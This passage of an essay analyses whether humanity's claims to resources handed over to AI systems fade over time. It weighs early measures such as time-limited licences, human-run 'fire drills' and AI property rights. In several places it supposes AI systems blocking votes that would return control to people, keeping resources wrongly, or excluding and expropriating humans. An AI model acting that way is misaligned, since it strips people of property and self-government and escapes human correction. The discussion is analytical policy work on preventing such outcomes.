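The loss from waiting is therefore 0.86 with moral fading and 0.80 without it, so fading accounts for only 0.06, or about 7% of the total. On these figures, anyone who isn't already worried about ordinary irreversibility has little reason to act early because of supersession.

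The result changes if the transfer can still be reversed, which might be the case if people could switch the systems off or if the systems were willing to return whatever justice required. If the chance of reversal were still 0.9 in year forty, fading alone would reduce the product to 0.36. Supersession therefore matters most in the more hopeful futures, where a valid claim would still get people something.

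The figure of 0.4 is much less precise than it looks. Waldron accepts that supersession comes in degrees but offers no way to measure them. He is also "far from adamant" that his analysis is correct. If there is an even chance that he is wrong and the claim doesn't fade at all, the expected valid share is 0.7, and the product in year forty is 0.07.

Multiplying the two numbers can also count the same problem twice. If only AI systems can run the power grids, that fact alone may make a sudden handover both impractical and unjust.

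The lost 0.6 isn't simply a waste, either. If supersession has really occurred, justice no longer requires those units to be returned, perhaps because someone else needs them. But people can still have good reason to avoid getting into that position. Suppose a woman on holiday hears that a family with a sick baby is about to break into her house in midwinter. She might agree that she couldn't throw them out once they were inside, and still ask a neighbour to lock the door and find them somewhere else to stay.

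### What early measures would prevent

Waldron doesn't discuss how humanity could prepare for supersession, but his account suggests that a measure is useful only if it blocks a change that would weaken humanity's claim or make it harder to act on.

Time-limited grants of authority would mainly affect expectations. A tenant with a five-year lease may love the house, but she knows she might have to leave. AI systems that ran the courts on a five-year licence could hardly say they had counted on running them for good. Control should return to people automatically unless they vote to renew the licence. If ending the licence required a vote, AI systems could keep control by blocking it. Even with automatic return, after several renewals people would expect another, and they might depend on AI courts as much as if the grant had been permanent.

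Limits on creating AI systems that have moral claims and depend on disputed resources would keep the need for those resources from growing. That growth is the hardest change to undo, because such systems can't fairly be left without support once they exist. The law could require anyone who makes new systems to show that the systems can run on resources whose ownership nobody disputes. The simplest rule would limit the energy that new copies may use, since regulators wouldn't have to decide which systems have moral claims.

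People could also put their objections on record. This would show that they hadn't abandoned their claim, which helped the Cowichan, but it wouldn't change anyone's need. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a danger called "legitimacy laundering", in which institutions open a formal channel for objections, reject almost all of them, and use the appearance of consultation to justify handing over more. If 10,000 people objected in a year and no transfer stopped, the record of their objections might be useful evidence for a future court, but it would be absurd to treat it as consent.

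Retained human competence would do more than any of these, because it would help with both the practical problem and the moral one. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills that they delegate to AI. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. This is hard to accept as a forecast, since people can learn a good deal from books and recordings even when no expert is left to teach them. But it is plausible that skills return more slowly than they fade, and that perfectly reliable AI would leave people most vulnerable in the long run, because they would never have to practise.

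The paper recommends "fire drills" for this reason. If people ran the power grids without AI for one week a year, at half the usual output, they would lose about 1% of the year's electricity. Suppose such drills kept the chance of reversal at 0.5 instead of 0.1. They might also keep the valid share at 0.7 instead of 0.4, because fewer lives would depend on AI operators. The product of the two would then be 0.35, almost nine times the 0.04 expected without drills.

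Compensation terms wouldn't prevent any of these changes, but they could make delay less profitable. AI systems might agree in advance to pay people all the income from any unit they wrongly kept. But they might then treat this payment as the price of keeping the unit. A nursery that charges parents for collecting their children late may find that more of them arrive late, because they think they have paid for the extra time. Rich AI systems might decide they could afford to keep excluding people from government. Any agreement would have to state that paying doesn't give them the right to do so.

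### Should AI systems own property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes that people let future AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own land or shares. Assadi works at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded. He argues that systems with something to lose would be less likely to revolt, and that if they seized everything people owned, each would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next.

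Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. He points to Russia after 1918, where output crashed when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so his example doesn't show how much of the damage came from expropriation.

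Goldstein and Salib made a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue could keep people and AI systems from trying to destroy each other. Assadi says their version assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, whereas his is meant to work even if people live entirely off what they own.

The podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, doubts that it would. He argues that Alaskans do useful work, but people in Assadi's future might not, so AI systems could exclude them without threatening anyone productive. Assadi replies that every AI system may become obsolete one day, so it would be unwise to help establish a rule that the useless lose their property. Filan answers that powerful systems might be glad to remove weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers.

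Assadi accepts that his argument depends on AI developing gradually, with many different systems that can't coordinate perfectly. He thinks the danger would be greatest if a powerful society of AI systems suddenly met human society, as British settlers met the Tasmanians, whom they killed or removed to a penal colony.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a more basic objection. A farmer's neighbours don't think he is a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property and ignore ours, especially if they could inspect each other's minds to check who was trustworthy.

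Assadi could reply that hens never sold land to anyone, whereas AI systems that had bought their land from people could hardly deny that people had owned it. But colonial history supports the objection. Settlers in New Zealand respected one another's titles to land that the Crown had bought from Ngāi Tahu for almost nothing. People can evidently keep a strict property system among themselves while treating outsiders very badly.

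Even if Assadi is right, his proposal could protect what people still had while weakening their claim to the rest, because AI systems would gain lawful titles and the expectations that come with them. By year forty, this might be worthwhile. On the earlier figures, the claim to the other 90 units would be worth 0.04 of 90, or 3.6 units. If the proposal raised people's chance of keeping their own 10 units from 0.5 to 0.9, it would be worth 4 units. Early on, when people could still recover almost everything, it would not be worthwhile. A compromise would be to let AI systems own savings but not land or power stations, so that they had something to lose but did not control what people need.

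### Reasons not to hurry

Early measures can do great harm if they slow useful work. Filan worries that Assadi's proposal would amount to a pause in AI development, since few companies would pay to train a system that could keep its wages. Such a system might have developed cancer treatments that benefited everyone. Assadi suggests letting companies keep a share of the system's earnings. A short licence could also slow useful work by discouraging an investor who needs twenty years to recover the cost of a power station. Barnett's point that delay leads to deaths is therefore a strong objection to a general freeze, but a very weak one to training human judges.

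Precautions could also wrong AI systems. If these systems have moral claims, people might commit an injustice by making them work without pay or erasing their attachments. Waldron's rule that an injustice should stop at once would then apply to people too, and it would forbid them to mistreat AI systems for forty years as a precaution. Such mistreatment might also be imprudent. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres, and he fears that denying AI systems rights would unite them against people.

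A promise to restore everyone's property would have another drawback because, like inherited compensation, it would protect today's inequalities. *On owning galaxies* criticises investors who expect their shares in AI companies to make them owners of whole galaxies. It argues that there is no reason to expect an AI system that really cared about humanity to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over.

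Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* mentions a gentler possibility, though its author isn't optimistic about it. Benevolent AI systems might gradually move everyone to an economy of abundance while letting wealthy people keep their relative status for a generation or two, so that they didn't feel robbed. Bentham's point about expectations would favour announcing the transition early, so that heirs didn't plan their lives around fortunes they wouldn't keep.

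Early action could also focus on self-government, which doesn't depend on how much anyone owns. For example, a law that let every adult vote on who ran the power grid would protect people whether or not they owned any of it.
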